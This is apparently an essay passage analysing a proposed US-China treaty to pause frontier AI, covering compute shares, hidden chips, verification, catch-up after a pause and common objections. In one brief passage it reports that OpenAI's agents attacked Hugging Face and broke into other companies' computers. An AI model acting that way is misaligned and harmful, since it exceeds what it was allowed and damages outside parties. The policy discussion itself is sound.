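A treaty between the United States and China could cover almost all frontier AI development. Together the two countries had about 90 per cent of the computing performance in Pilz and colleagues' partial list of AI supercomputers. Even a treaty with 150 members would hardly affect the frontier if the United States stayed out.

The length of the delay depends on the best developer outside the agreement, so including China matters more than one might expect from its 15 per cent share of computing. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint halt by the two countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Adding China would therefore raise the share of computing covered from 75 to 90 per cent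 but make the delay about four times as long.

Outsiders would find it harder to catch up if they could not buy chips. Blocking sales would require help from Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which control the main chokepoints in chipmaking. Taiwan's status makes its membership awkward, and Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept inspections without signing, as it does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The nuclear treaty has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built weapons. A treaty meant to slow AI could still work after a few such failures, but a single one would defeat a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence.

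An agreement also has to cover hidden chips. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, about 160 H100s, which would cost roughly $5 million, could complete 10<sup>24</sup> operations in six months. About 10,600 could repeat GPT-5's training in the same time, if Epoch's estimate for that model is right. In 2026, about 600,000 H200s, which calculate as fast as H100s, were sitting in Hong Kong. A government that hid 2 per cent of a stock that size, about 12,000 chips, could train a model well above the limit.

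josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, distinguishes methods that one country can use alone from those that need the other's cooperation. Alone, a government can use satellites and spies, follow chip sales, and look for buildings that draw a lot of power. These methods may find a suspicious data centre, but they can't easily show what its chips are doing. Training and serving customers use the same machines, so Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors constant physical access. They hope that tamper-resistant features built into chips will eventually make some of these visits unnecessary, but that technology is at an early stage.

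The easiest agreement to verify may not be the one that slows AI most. Inspectors could count data centres under construction fairly reliably, but if countries agreed only to halt construction, developers could still train new models on existing computers. A ban on research would slow progress more, but a small team could break it without anyone noticing.

### Catching up after a pause

A worldwide pause, like one at a single company, would usually delay AI by less time than the pause lasts. At its recent pace, world computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient in that time, the two contribute about equally and together multiply what developers can do by about ten.

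Suppose governments halt large training runs and research on algorithms for 12 months, but companies keep installing chips. When work resumes, developers are 12 months behind but have 3.3 times as much computing power. If this lets them advance at one and a half times the usual speed for a year before returning to the old pace, they make up six months and remain six months behind. If the Epoch Capabilities Index would otherwise rise 14 points a year, it would be 14 points below that path when the halt ended and 7 points below it a year later.

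| What stops for 12 months | What keeps improving | Possible lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Chips and algorithms | Little, once developers have trained new models |
| Large training runs and algorithm research | Chips | About 6 months |
| Training, research and the installation of new chips | Neither | About 12 months |

These figures probably exaggerate the catch-up. Researchers test algorithms by training models, so a ban on large training runs would slow algorithm research even if that research were still allowed. Developers also learn from each new model about problems they could not have foreseen, and a larger computer doesn't replace that experience. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they could use them only to serve customers.

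Safety researchers would have the full 12 months to study existing models, even if developers later made up half of the lost time. But they would then have to cope with capabilities arriving 50% faster than before. To avoid this, a government could raise the limit on training gradually at the end of a pause instead of lifting it all at once.

### Objections to a pause

Many people think a pause would fail because governments don't want one. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, took Trump's refusal and the hostile Chinese reaction to Amodei's essay as signs that a pause "ain't happening". Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist. They propose starting with transparency and other easy measures, and expect leaders to accept more once they understand the danger.

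Public opinion gives this reply some support. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, quoted by josefely, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent thought it too slow. But respondents who worry about jobs or electricity bills may not want Chinese inspectors in American data centres. A serious accident might persuade both governments more quickly than opinion polls, and josefely's own scenario for an agreement begins after such an accident.

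A pause might also fail because a government cheats. Cheating would take only a small number of chips, which makes this a strong objection to a strict ban but a weaker one to a modest slowdown. If both countries agreed to halve their pace, a secret project with a few thousand chips would help the government running it, but probably not enough to overtake laboratories with hundreds of thousands.

Others fear a pause would backfire by creating an overhang, a stock of unused chips and ideas that causes a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. The jump would be more dangerous if the agreement collapsed, because every country would rush to use the chips at once. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem and considered a treaty that would dismantle AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to break out. They chose to keep the chips so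 that people could go on using existing AI, which makes the treaty easier to accept but riskier if it fails. They rely on inspections and enforcement to prevent a breakout.

A pause could also protect the leading companies. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb the cost of rules and shape common standards more easily than new competitors can. This is a reasonable worry about Amodei's plan, since the leading companies would help write its standards. It applies less to the MIRI draft, which would stop those companies from doing the work that keeps them ahead and would not restrict small training runs.

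The Blaze also recalls that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, when Amodei was its research director. The model now looks harmless. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act on their own and safety researchers could have learned little from them. He changed his mind after AI began to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The false alarm over GPT-2 is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it is a poor guide to systems that have already broken into other companies' computers.

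Some supporters of a pause would rather wait until AI systems can help with safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that if developers had trained a dangerous model by then, governments would have to control everyone who could run it as well as everyone who could train another. They also doubt that early human-level systems would be both trustworthy and capable enough to solve the safety problem quickly. A later pause would waste less time if the danger is still far off, but it might come too late if AI improves suddenly.

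Amodei rejects stopping AI development partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi points out that this is an objection only to stopping unilaterally, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Amodei's other reasons, AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, would still apply to such a pause. He hopes AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so he thinks a pause of decades would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up some benefits, but they consider even a 10 per cent risk of extinction far too high to justify keeping them. The disagreement is largely about how likely disaster is, and better inspections would not settle it.

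The last common fear is that a temporary pause would become permanent. One OpenAI employee who signed the July letter promised to fight any system of "endless unachievable gates". The MIRI draft gives some grounds for this worry, because its conditions for ending the restrictions are demanding and not yet precise. Its voting rules would also let either the United States or China keep the training limits in place after the other was ready to raise them. The head of the technical body could change a limit for 30 days in an emergency, but a lasting change would need both countries' approval.

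The treaty would also require governments to track researchers and concentrate AI computers in supervised sites, and an authoritarian government could abuse both powers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present race could leave superintelligence under the control of perhaps one to ten people, which would be worse. That answer will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon. For those who think it is distant or impossible, the treaty would create these powers for little benefit. For them, a fixed expiry date that governments had to vote to extend would be a better safeguard than a promise to lift the restrictions when AI is safe.
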